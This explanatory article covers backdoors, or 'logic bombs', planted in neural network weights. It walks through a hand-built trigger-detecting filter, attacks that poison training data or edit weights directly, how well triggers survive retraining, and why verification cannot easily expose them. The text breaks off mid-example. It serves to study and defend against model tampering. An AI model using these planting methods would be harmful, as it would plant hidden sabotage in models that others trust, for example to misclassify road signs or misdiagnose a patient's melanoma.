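# Logic bombs in the weights of convolutional networks trained by others, and why their behaviour is hard to anticipate

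## What is a logic bomb in a neural network, and how does it reach a user?

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *logic bomb* in ordinary software as, in essence, code that somebody deliberately hides in a system and that does damage once certain conditions hold. Researchers also use the term for behaviour that someone plants in a neural network when training or altering it. The behaviour stays dormant until a chosen condition holds, then produces an output that the planter chose. Most researchers call this a "backdoor" or "trojan", and call the condition the "trigger".

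A recent criminal case involved a logic bomb in ordinary software. Davis Lu was a developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, where a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his duties and system access. He then wrote a routine into the company's systems that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025), he named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", which was the company's register of accounts. The routine did nothing until 9 September 2019, when the company put him on leave and disabled his account. It then affected thousands of users around the world. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in August 2025.

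Normal use before that September day would never have triggered the lockout, but anyone who read the source code could have found the condition, because the name Lu chose nearly stated it. A logic bomb in a neural network also lies dormant, but no readable line of code states its condition. Understanding where the condition can sit instead requires a rough idea of what a network consists of.

### Convolutional networks and held-out accuracy

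Convolutional neural networks made modern image recognition work. A convolutional network takes in an image as an array of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one, and passes them through a series of layers. A convolutional layer contains small grids of weights called filters. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each number in the patch by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, then moves the filter to the next patch.

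A three-by-three filter might have −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right. The weighted sum is 3 over a patch that is dark (0) in the left and middle columns and bright (1) in the right, 0 over an evenly lit patch, and −3 over a patch where only the left column is bright. The network usually then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Only the first patch now gives a nonzero result, so with ReLU the filter detects edges that go from dark on the left to bright on the right.

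Later layers apply their own weights to the outputs of earlier ones, and in this way edges combine into corners, shapes and parts of objects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, write the general step as

a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

where a_(i−1) stands for the numbers that come out of the previous layer, w_i and b_i for the weights and biases of the current one, and φ for a function such as ReLU. The last layer produces one score for each class the network knows, for instance "stop sign" or "speed limit". These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

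Training sets the network's weights using labelled data, which are images paired with their correct answers. The training program measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces this error fastest. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, give the step as w ← w − α∇E, where E is the error, ∇E its slope with respect to the weights and α the size of the step. The program repeats this until the weights barely change. Finding the best possible weights is intractable in general, so people accept weights that are good enough. Two training runs can therefore produce quite different weights even when nobody has tampered with either.

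The developer then needs to know whether the network has learned the task or only memorised its examples. To find out, the developer keeps some of the labelled images out of training and measures the share of them that the finished network gets right. People usually judge a network, their own or someone else's, by this share, which is called the held-out accuracy.

### One input or a whole class of inputs

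*Modular Learning Component Attacks* (Zhang, Ji and Wang, 2017) takes the term "logic bomb" from software security and uses it in its narrowest sense. The paper describes a recognition system with two parts. A feature extractor g turns an image into a list of descriptive numbers, and a classifier f turns this list into a class. The adversary supplies the extractor. He picks one input x* and one class y*, then alters g into a version ĝ that makes the system assign x* to y* with high probability. The pair (x*, y*) is the logic bomb, and feeding x* to the system triggers it. In one example, x* is an image of the face of someone who isn't authorized to enter, and y* is the decision to let that person in.

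Zhang and colleagues also require the change to be hidden in two ways. The altered weights must stay close to the genuine ones (ĝ ≈ g), which they call syntactic indiscernibility. The system must also behave as before on every input x other than x*, so that f(ĝ(x)) ≈ f(g(x)), which they call semantic indiscernibility. The adversary must achieve this without knowing which classifier the developer will attach, or whether the developer will retrain the whole system or only the classifier, but does have some of the developer's training data.

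Gu and colleagues define the trigger as a secret property rather than a single input. Let P(x) be 1 if image x has the property and 0 if it does not. Whenever P(x) = 1, the tampered network must output l(x), where l is a rule the attacker chooses, and this output must differ from the one an honestly trained network would give. Their standard example is a traffic-sign classifier, where P(x) is 1 when a particular sticker appears on the sign, and l relabels a stop sign as a speed limit. The attacker need not have seen the sign, the street or the weather in advance. They also allow an untargeted version, in which any wrong output will do.

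The narrow definition is a special case of the broad one. Let P(x) be 1 when x is exactly x* and 0 for every other image, and let l(x*) be y*. This gives one input with one forced output, as in Zhang and colleagues, provided that an honestly trained network would have given a different output. Their logic bomb is therefore the smallest possible backdoor, measured by the number of inputs that trigger it. Their definition is stricter about concealment, because it requires the weights to resemble those of a genuine network, whereas Gu and colleagues require only good accuracy on the recipient's held-out data. A recipient who has outsourced all of the training has no genuine version to compare the weights with.

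A trigger can be broader than a single image but narrower than every image with a sticker. Liu and colleagues describe an access-control system whose vendor has trained the network to mistake a spy's face for an authorised person's. Any photograph of the spy's face works, in any light, but nobody else's does. A broader trigger is more useful to the attacker but easier to discover. Anyone with the sticker can use it on any stop sign, but each image of a stickered sign is also a chance for somebody to notice. If the trigger is a single chosen image, the attacker can do far less with it, and a tester is very unlikely to find it by chance.

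NIST (2025) makes a similar division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Targeted poisoning changes a model's answer on a small number of selected samples, while backdoor poisoning changes it on samples that contain the trigger. Poisoning here means interference during training, which is one way to plant a logic bomb. Somebody with access to the finished weights can also plant one by altering them directly.

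*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large survey of the subject. It is the final report of TrojAI, a multi-year research programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm. It too defines a trojaned model as one that has been deliberately altered and has a trigger the malicious party controls. It adds that a trojan could also be hidden in the architecture, meaning the layout of the layers and the functions between them, for example by replacing a standard function with a doctored version. A recipient who specified the architecture can at least check the delivered layout against the specification. There is no specification for the weights, because the recipient needed someone else to find their values.

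### Errors, adversarial examples and infected files

A logic bomb differs from an ordinary error in a neural network because somebody chose the inputs on which the network fails and can trigger the failure at will. All trained networks make mistakes, and a single wrong answer looks the same whether or not anybody planned it. Liu and colleagues compare logic bombs with hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a computer chip. Neither has a visible effect on the vast majority of inputs. But a neural network computes approximately and its users tolerate occasional errors, so an error in testing doesn't prove malice. An engineer checking a chip may also have a trusted chip to compare it with, while the buyer of a network has no such reference.

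This distinction concerns the network's history, which the recipient cannot see. A network trained honestly sometimes learns a shortcut, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow. An outsider who discovers the shortcut may be able to exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an existing network misclassifies it. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". NIST describes how Eykholt and colleagues defeated a sign classifier by fixing black and white stickers to road signs. Nobody had tampered with the classifier, so the researchers had to find a pattern to which it was already vulnerable. The planter of a logic bomb can instead choose any sticker that will look innocent in the street and train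 the network to react to it.

Logic bombs and adversarial examples can still be hard to tell apart from outside the network. NIST also describes universal perturbations, single small changes that cause misclassification when added to most images. In a network with no logic bomb, such a change acts a lot like a trigger. Gu and colleagues expect that a cure for adversarial examples would not also remove logic bombs. Their reasoning seems good, since neural networks are meant to detect properties of their inputs and respond to them differently. There is no reason that a method that stopped networks from reacting to imperceptible noise would also stop them from reacting to a clearly visible yellow square.

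Model files can also carry ordinary malicious software. Reese and colleagues report that such files have been found in a model repository, and that they did not rely on hidden triggers. The harm comes from code that runs on the recipient's computer, and the network's answers may still be correct. Removing all executable code from the file deals with that danger, but it does not remove a logic bomb in the weights, which consists entirely of the numbers the recipient wanted.

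### Outsourced training and downloaded networks

People use weights trained by others because training is expensive. In 2017 Gu and colleagues wrote that it can take weeks of computation on many processors. They also reported that two days before the deadline for that year's largest machine-learning conference, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors had reached its maximum of $144 an hour. Few individuals or firms own enough hardware to avoid renting such machines.

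Under outsourced training, the recipient sends a provider the training data and a description of the network, including the number and size of its layers and the function φ. The provider sends back the weights. Before doing so, it can add images with labels of its own choosing, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or write some of the weights by hand, all without the recipient seeing. The culprit may also be someone other than the provider. Reese and colleagues point out that platforms for training and running models keep many customers' weights on shared machines, where an intruder, or an employee with legitimate access, could alter them.

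The other route is through a network that someone has already trained. The recipient downloads it from a public repository or buys it from a vendor, and often adapts it to a new task, which is called transfer learning. The early convolutional layers detect edges and shapes that are useful for almost any picture, so it may be enough to replace the last few layers and retrain those, which takes hours instead of the weeks needed for full training. This route is harder for the planter because the hidden behaviour must survive changes that he does not control, but he may reach many more victims with one file.

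Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how common such reuse was. They found 27,123 projects active on GitHub in 2016 that used machine learning, of which 3,738, or 13.8 per cent, relied on at least one of seven popular pre-trained components. Five of these components were image networks and two were tools for representing words. The count is old and covers only seven components, so it is better evidence of how early developers adopted the practice than of how common it is today. Zhang and colleagues also observed that a bad component can sit inside another component, or arrive years later in an update that a busy developer installs without inspection. A few years afterwards, TrojAI started from the same situation and concentrated on examining finished models, because organisations that get them from vendors, repositories or transfer learning often know little or nothing about how they were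 trained.

### The acceptance rule

On both routes the recipient usually checks the network by measuring its accuracy on labelled images that were not used to train it. Gu and colleagues write the rule as A(F, D) ≥ a*, meaning that the recipient accepts the network F if its accuracy A on the held-out data D reaches an agreed level a*. That level may come from knowledge of the task, from the score of a simpler network that the recipient trained in-house, or from a contract with the provider. Someone who downloads a network may have no private test images and may have to use the public ones that accompany it, which are also available to the planter.

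The rule is sensible because it exposes both careless training and crude sabotage. Gu and colleagues discuss an attack by Shen and colleagues on a network that many parties train jointly. By poisoning 10 per cent of the data, an attacker made the network misclassify one class with a 99 per cent success rate. Testing the network on held-out images of that class would reveal the attack immediately. NIST likewise considers that attacks which degrade a model's overall performance can usually be detected with standard performance measures.

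A logic bomb gets through testing because held-out accuracy is an average over the kinds of input the recipient thought to collect. Liu and colleagues therefore require the trigger to come from outside the legitimate distribution of inputs, since a trigger from inside it would turn up in testing and lower the accuracy. Suppose the recipient has 10,000 labelled images of road signs and requires 97 per cent accuracy, and the trigger is a sticker. If none of the images shows the sticker, the network's measured accuracy is unaffected, even if it responds to the sticker every time. If 20 images show it by chance and the network gets them all wrong, that adds at most 20 errors, or 0.2 percentage points, when the requirement allows 300.

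The planter knows that the user will test the network. Gu and colleagues list reaching the required accuracy a* as the adversary's first goal, before the hidden behaviour, because a network that falls short is never used. The test therefore stops only those planters whose networks miss a*. It also assumes that future inputs will arrive in much the same way as the test images did, which is reasonable for an honest network, but with a logic bomb, somebody who knows the trigger decides which input arrives and when.

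## How can ordinary weights hold a hidden condition?

Davis Lu's routine explicitly checked whether the company had disabled his account and, if so, locked everyone out. A convolutional network has no "if" statements and carries out the same multiplications and additions on every image. But ReLU, the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, can act as the "if". When a weighted sum is positive for a few inputs and negative for the rest, ReLU sets it to zero for the rest, so it affects the network's answer only for those few.

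### A detector made of nine weights

Suppose that images are black and white, with 0 for a dark pixel and 1 for a bright one, and that the trigger is a small x of five bright pixels. A filter that detects it has a weight of +1 wherever the x is bright and −1 everywhere else:

```
+1  −1  +1
−1  +1  −1
+1  −1  +1
```

The filter's bias is −4.5. When a patch matches the pattern exactly, the five positive weights fall on bright pixels and the four negative weights fall on dark ones, so the sum is 5 and the bias brings it down to 0.5. Every pixel that differs from the pattern lowers the sum by 1, whether it is a bright pixel missing from the x or an extra one beside it. A patch that differs in d pixels therefore gives 0.5 − d. This is negative when d is at least 1, so ReLU turns it into 0. The filter therefore responds to only one of the 512 possible patches of nine black-and-white pixels.

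The detector must also affect the score for a class. For example, the last layer could multiply the detector's output by 100 and add the result to the score for "speed limit".

| Patch under the filter | Weighted sum | With the bias | After ReLU | Added to "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact x | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| The x with one bright pixel missing | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The x with one extra bright pixel | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
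| Nine bright pixels | 1 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine dark pixels | 0 | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |

This filter can be planted among the ordinary filters of a small sign classifier. Given a picture of a stop sign, 28 pixels by 28, the ordinary filters produce a score of 12 for "stop sign", 3 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning". The planted filter passes over 676 positions and outputs zero at each, because the x appears at none of them. The scores stay exactly as they would be without the planted filter, and the network classifies the picture as a stop sign.

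Now suppose the network receives the same picture with the x in one corner. The five extra pixels make little difference to the ordinary filters, so we can treat their scores as unchanged. The planted filter gives 0.5 at one position, which adds 50 to the score for "speed limit". The scores are now 12, 53 and 1, so the network classifies the picture as "speed limit".

Without ReLU, the same weights would make every dark patch contribute −4.5 × 100 = −450 to the speed-limit score. This would happen at hundreds of positions in every image, so the network would never recognise a speed-limit sign.

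The bias determines how strict the condition is. With a bias of −3.5, the filter would also respond to the nine patches that differ from the x in a single pixel, so ten of the 512 possible patches would activate it. Real photographs contain shades of grey, so the condition needs some tolerance. If the bright pixels have a value of 0.95 and the dark ones 0.02, the original filter gives 4.75 − 0.08 − 4.5 = 0.17. This adds 17 to the speed-limit score, which still beats "stop sign" by 20 to 12. The trigger would fail in much poorer light. A planter who wants it to work at dusk has to loosen the condition, which makes it more likely to go off by accident.

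More complicated conditions need more units of the same kind. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) built each of the logical operations "and", "or" and "not" from a single neuron, which computes a weighted sum and then applies a function such as ReLU. If a and b are the outputs of two detectors, each either 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and ReLU(1 − a) is 1 only when a is 0. The x detector is itself an "and" over nine pixels. These three operations can express any logical condition, so a large enough network can hold any condition that someone can state in terms of an image's pixels.

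### Training on false labels

Gu and colleagues explain their backdoors with a three-part picture. An ordinary network classifies the image, a second network detects the trigger, and a merging layer compares their outputs and gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the second network detects the trigger. The toy classifier has the same three parts, with the weight of 100 as the merging layer. But a provider who trains a network to order cannot attach a second one, because the recipient has specified the architecture and would notice the addition. The provider has to find weights that make the specified layers do all three jobs.

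The provider can find these weights through ordinary training. He copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the label he wants. The training data then contains pairs of nearly identical stop signs, one labelled "stop sign" and the other, with a sticker, labelled "speed limit". A network that ignored the sticker would get one of each pair wrong. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so the weights gradually form a feature that responds to the sticker and a link from this feature to the speed-limit score. The clean images keep the feature narrow, because if it also responded to signs without stickers, the network would make errors on those images.

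Nobody has to design a filter to detect the condition, or know which weights will hold it. The training program may be the same one an honest provider would run. The same weights can serve as both classifier and detector, so the finished network doesn't necessarily have a boundary between the two.

### Digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, in which every neuron takes input from every output of the previous layer. A version trained without a backdoor got 99.5 per cent of the digits right. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. The researchers checked that this corner was dark in all the original images, so no unaltered image would contain the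 trigger.

They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another, using the single pixel as the trigger. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the untampered network, and in some cases slightly below it. At most 0.09 per cent of triggered images failed to receive the planted label. In a harder version, the trigger raised every digit by one, so the network had to recognise the digit correctly before giving the wrong answer. The tampered network gave the planted answer on more than 99 per cent of triggered images. It made errors on 0.48 per cent of clean images, against 0.50 per cent for the untampered one, so even a network this small evidently had enough capacity for the extra task.

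The corner of a digit image is an easy place for a trigger because it is always dark and in the same spot, so road signs are a better test. Gu and colleagues used a network that finds signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower.

The three tampered networks classified stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3 per cent of the time with the yellow square, 94.2 with the bomb and 93.7 with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent respectively, against 90.0 for the untampered network. The bomb network's accuracy fell further on clean speed-limit signs, where it classified only 76.3 per cent correctly, against 88.3 for the untampered network.

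A sticker also covers part of the sign, which might cause errors in any network. But when the researchers tested an untampered network on signs with the yellow square, it got 82.0 per cent right. A network trained to give a random wrong answer whenever the square appeared got 1.3 per cent right. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and a tampered network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This was one photograph of one sign, but the network had learned the trigger only from stickers added to images by computer.

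### Where the detector sits

When Gu and colleagues drew the first-layer filters of the digit networks as pictures, some were plainly dedicated to detecting the trigger, much like the filter in the toy example. They found no such filters in the road-sign networks. They think this is partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so no fixed grid of pixels would match them all. The network probably builds its sticker detector over several layers, as it does its stop-sign detector.

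The detector became visible only in the last convolutional layer. The researchers averaged that layer's outputs over clean images and over triggered images, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference revealed three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. The researchers could make this comparison because they already knew the trigger and could produce as many stickered images as they liked.

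With the same advantage, researchers have recently found something similar in a newer kind of network. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them, instead of sliding filters across the picture. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, examined 33 such networks in which planted triggers worked 97.7 per cent of the time on average. They took pairs of images with and without the trigger, and computed the average difference between their internal activations, meaning the numbers that pass from one layer to the next:

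r = average of (x_triggered − x_clean)

This gives a direction in the space of activations. In the toy network it would point along the output of the planted filter and nowhere else, but in a real network it can be a mixture of many neurons. When Karayalçin and colleagues added such a direction to the activations of clean images, 93.7 per cent of these images went to the planted class. They then removed the direction from the weights by replacing each relevant weight matrix W with

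W_new = W − r rᵀ W

where r now has length one. The second term is the part of the layer's output that lies along r, so the altered layer can no longer write anything in that direction. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that receive the planted answer, fell from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent. Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on images without the trigger, fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 per cent.

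This is good evidence that a single direction carries most of the condition in these networks, though not in every case. The removal failed for a trigger made of a faint pattern blended into the whole image, in networks trained on one of the three image collections. Triggers usually took effect through a sharp change within two or three layers, but which layers depended on the type of trigger.

### One patient's image

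A sticker appears in thousands of training images, so a network has many chances to learn it. The logic bomb of Zhang and colleagues had to respond to a single image, even after the developer retrained the network. They tested it on a system that sorts photographs of skin lesions into malignant melanomas and benign moles. The system extracted features with Inception.v3, a convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs. The researchers had 708 pictures of melanomas and 1,633 of moles, all confirmed by biopsy, and set aside a quarter for testing. The untampered system got 80.4 per cent right.

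In each of 156 trials, the researchers picked one melanoma from the test images and altered the extractor so that the system would call it benign. A real patient misdiagnosed this way might not be treated in time. The simulated adversary had half of the developer's training images. The method, roughly, adjusted weights that strongly influenced the answer for the target image and seemed to matter little for others. The simulated developer then retrained the whole system, including the extractor, on its own data.

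The success rate depended on how much each weight could change. It rose from 52 per cent with a limit of 0.00025 to 100 per cent with a limit of 0.004. It also depended on the rule for selecting the weights. The best setting gave 99.9 per cent, and two others gave 75.7 and 66.7 per cent. The 100 per cent in the abstract is therefore a best case. The text of the paper also gives 80 per cent for what seems to be the setting that gave 99.9 per cent.

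The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of weights altered. The figure is 3.3 per cent in the abstract, 3.3 per thousand in the introduction, and "less than 0.33%" in a passage in the results. The table of results gives 0.34 per thousand, which matches the 0.03 per cent in the summary of that experiment. These last two figures are closest to the data, so the true share is most likely about 3.4 weights in 10,000, or several thousand of the network's more than 20 million weights.

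The tampered and untampered systems disagreed on about 3.26 per cent of the test images from other patients, or roughly 19 out of 585. Two honestly trained systems would also disagree on some images, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often, so it is unclear how much of the difference the tampering caused.

The group's larger study the following year, *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), allowed for slightly noisy or blurred versions of the target image, since an adversary cannot expect the system to receive exactly the same pixels. In the skin-cancer case, 73 per cent of the altered extractors worked with all the system designs the group tried. In a face-recognition system, the attack made a chosen image pass for a chosen person 97 per cent of the time.

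### Why one answer can change while the others stay the same

Someone can change a network's answer for one image while leaving its answers for nearly all others unchanged, even though every image passes through the same weights. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the high dimension and non-linearity of modern networks.

A rough calculation shows why small weight changes can single out one image more easily when there are many inputs. If a weighted sum has 5,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and every weight changes by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum for a target image, that sum rises by 5,000 × 0.001 = 5. For an unrelated image, about half the changes raise the sum and half lower it, so it typically moves by only 0.001 × √5,000, or about 0.07, roughly a seventieth as much. With four inputs, the figures would be 0.004 and 0.002, and the change could hardly single out anything. Real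 images resemble each other much more than random strings of +1 and −1 do, so the separation is less clean in practice.

Non-linearity helps keep the change local. In a linear classifier the boundary between two classes is flat, and moving it to change the label of one melanoma also moves it for every lesion along that side. A network with ReLU has a boundary made of many small pieces, and a change can bend the piece near the target and leave the rest almost where it was. Zhang and colleagues point out that large networks can memorise an entire training set with arbitrary labels, which is a much harder task than memorising one more image.

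They also cite the universal approximation theorem, which holds that a network with a single hidden layer can describe any continuous function. This is weaker support, since the theorem only establishes that suitable weights exist, not that a few small changes to an already trained network will reach them. Their experiments are more relevant. In a different system, which predicted diseases from medical records, they varied the number of dimensions that represented each medical event. With one type of classifier and disorders of the heart rhythm, going from 50 to 200 dimensions raised the success rate from 60.6 to 72.7 per cent and lowered the disagreement on other patients from 1.03 to 0.61 per cent. The results for other diseases and classifiers mostly went the same way.

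### Weights written by hand

Someone wrote the toy detector's nine weights and its bias by hand, without any training. Hong and colleagues showed that a person can do much the same to a real network. They took networks that had been trained without tampering and changed some of the weights directly, without mislabelled images or further training.

A hidden condition can be built from parts of the network that contribute little. Hong and colleagues found that they could interfere with about 90 per cent of the individual filters in a convolutional network while losing less than 5 per cent in accuracy. Some neurons in an unaltered network also respond to arbitrary patterns unrelated to the task, and the later layers give these responses little weight. An attacker can take a network that is already trained and alter such neurons so that they detect the trigger and raise the score of the class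 he has chosen.

The attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time on four image collections (handwritten digits, house numbers, small pictures of objects and faces of celebrities) and with four architectures. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than about 3 percentage points. The researchers needed only a few dozen to a few hundred images similar to the original training data, and no access to that data itself. Keeping a training set free of mislabelled examples therefore does not protect a network if someone can alter its weights afterwards.

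Even very small changes to the weights can affect current systems. *FlipVLA* (2026) studies two models that control robots using camera images and instructions. It reports that flipping a limited number of bits in their stored weights planted triggers with 90 to 100 per cent success and lowered success on ordinary tasks by at most 1.5 percentage points.

### What survives retraining

Gu and colleagues tested whether a trigger survives transfer learning by adapting a tampered network for American road signs to recognise Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might. They kept the convolutional layers and replaced the three fully connected layers at the end with new ones, trained from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs.

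The resulting network got 74.9 per cent of clean Swedish signs right, slightly more than the 72.7 per cent of a network adapted from an untampered original. With the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, while the other network's fell only to 70.2 per cent. The groups of neurons that had responded to the sticker on American signs also responded to it on Swedish ones. The trigger had survived, but its effect was weak, since the network still recognised most stickered signs.

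The paper's abstract gives a larger effect, an average drop of 25 per cent. This figure comes from a version in which the researchers multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20. Accuracy on stickered signs fell to 45.1 per cent, about 25 points below the honest network's 70.2, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent. The experiment confirms that these neurons caused the errors.

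The toy network suggests why a detector can outlast training on clean data. Let h be the detector's output and v the weight that links it to the speed-limit score s. Training changes v in proportion to

∂E/∂v = h × ∂E/∂s

and h is zero on every clean image, so v stays where it is. The nine weights of the filter don't move either, because ReLU is flat below zero and a small change in them has no effect on the output. In short, training corrects weights that contribute to errors, and a dormant detector contributes to none. (Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would wear the detector down over time.)

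Replacing the last layers, by contrast, removes v itself. The detector still responds to the sticker, but nothing connects it to the class the planter chose. This fits the Swedish result, in which the sticker caused more errors without forcing any particular answer. The new layers had probably never learned to use the detector's neurons, since clean Swedish signs hardly activated them.

A light adaptation can defeat a trigger even if it disrupts only the trigger's link to a class. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) describes a network for handwritten digits whose trigger had worked every time. The researchers retrained only the last layer, using clean data, and kept the rest frozen. The trigger's success rate fell to 57.41 per cent on the original digits, 0.25 per cent on a larger set of handwritten characters and 3.2 per cent on pictures of clothing.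 Someone who plants a trigger therefore cannot count on frozen early layers to produce a particular answer on a new task.

Retraining the whole network usually does more damage to a logic bomb than retraining part of it. A detector deep inside a network depends on the outputs of earlier filters, and if those filters change, the combination it responds to may no longer occur. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that retraining every layer virtually eliminates an ordinary planted trigger, although triggers designed for transfer learning can still work if the recipient freezes the relevant layers. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of planted weights in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, a paper mainly about triggers built into a network's layout. They adapted a classifier for German road signs to a smaller set of Belgian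 ones. A trigger learned from mislabelled images faded slowly, but one written into the weights by hand was gone after one pass through the new data.

The skin-cancer experiment is an exception, because its logic bomb survived retraining of the whole system. The trigger was a single image, and the adversary had prepared the extractor with half of the developer's training data. Few adversaries would know that much about a developer they had never met.

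Another way to reuse a network is distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to imitate the answers of the old one, the teacher. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that artificial triggers worked nearly every time in the teacher but almost never in a student trained on clean images. The student had copied the teacher's answers only on images without the trigger, so it had never encountered the behaviour. The paper's title refers to an exception, where the planted rule also applies to some ordinary images and the student learns it from those.

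Retraining still does not reliably remove planted behaviour. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, report that such behaviour can survive retraining of every layer on clean data in current vision networks, with success rates of up to 97 per cent, whereas the success rate of an earlier kind of attack fell from 99 per cent to zero. Less elaborate triggers may also persist in part. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) covers attacks on CLIP, a widely used pair of networks that matches images with text. When the trigger entered as a developer adapted CLIP to a new task, further training on clean images lowered its average success rate only from 84.4 to 64.6 per cent.

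According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), developers typically use CLIP's image network without retraining it, and build search engines, chat systems that accept pictures, and safety-critical applications on top. In the tests of *CLIP-Inspector*, triggers planted in this image network succeeded between 86.1 and 99.7 per cent of the time, depending on the pattern. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and vehicles, warns that one compromised network of this kind passes its hidden behaviour on to every task that depends on it.

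## Why can the behaviour not be read off the weights?

The recipient of a network has every number in it. The weights, the architecture and the exact arithmetic, including the order in which the computer adds numbers, determine the output for every possible image, so nothing about a logic bomb is secret in principle. A recipient who suspects a particular image can run the network on it. But it is hard to work out from the weights how the network will respond to images the recipient has not tested, and any of these could be the trigger.

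### Decidable but not tractable

Whether a convolutional network's behaviour has a given property is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer. The network performs a fixed number of steps on a fixed number of pixels, each with a limited number of values, so someone could run it on every possible image and list the outputs. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, therefore does not explain why the behaviour is hard to read off the weights. The theorem holds that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But it concerns programs that may run forever and accept inputs of any length.

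Testing every possible image would take far too long. The toy sign classifier takes black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. A machine that had tested a billion billion images every second since the beginning of the universe would have finished about 4 × 10^35 of them. With 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images rises to about 10^1888. Somebody would also have to mark the answers, and almost all of these images are random speckle for which no answer is right or wrong.

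A practical method has to draw conclusions about many images at once, and it can only get them from the weights.

### Why single weights mean little

An engineer who suspects a program may scan its source code for an odd line. The toy detector seems to invite a similar search, because the weight of 100 that links it to the "speed limit" score is much larger than its other weights. But that number is partly an accident of how its designer wrote the network down. For any positive number c,

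ReLU(c × z) = c × ReLU(z)

so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's answers exactly as they were.

| c | Filter weights | Bias | Link to "speed limit" | Added when the x is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | +1 and −1 | −4.5 | 100 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| 10 | +10 and −10 | −45 | 10 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| 100 | +100 and −100 | −450 | 1 | 50 × 1 = 50 |

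With c = 10, the weight of 100 no longer appears. The filter's weights are now larger, but anyone can rescale ordinary filters in the same way, so a network without a logic bomb may contain weights just as large. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also does not change what the network computes, so a layer of 100 units has about 10^158 equivalent orders.

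An analyst can correct for some of this. In the toy network, the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight is 100 in every row of the table, so comparing products would still expose the detector. The comparison becomes harder when a signal passes through many layers. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a backdoor that needed a weight of about 2^54, or 18 quadrillion. They spread it over as many as 50 extra layers, where the typical weight was only about 2. A recipient who had specified the architecture would notice the extra layers. Statistical classifiers trained on many clean and trojaned networks can detect subtler signs than one large number, but they estimate only whether a network has a trojan, not what the trojan does.

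A weight in a later layer is also hard to interpret by itself because it multiplies the output of another unit, and what that output represents depends on all the weights before it.

### Proving what a network never does

Formal verification tries to prove that a network's outputs meet a condition for every input in a range, without running the network on each one. The user specifies the range and the condition, which together are called a property. The verifier then either proves the property or finds an input that violates it, called a counterexample.

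ReLUs make a network's behaviour hard to read off its weights. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any fixed choice of which ReLUs pass their input on, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and standard methods can quickly determine whether these have a solution. But n ReLUs allow 2^n such choices, and a naive verifier may have to check them all. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90 cases.

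*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a suitable hint lets someone check a "yes" answer quickly, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Nobody has found a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

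The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

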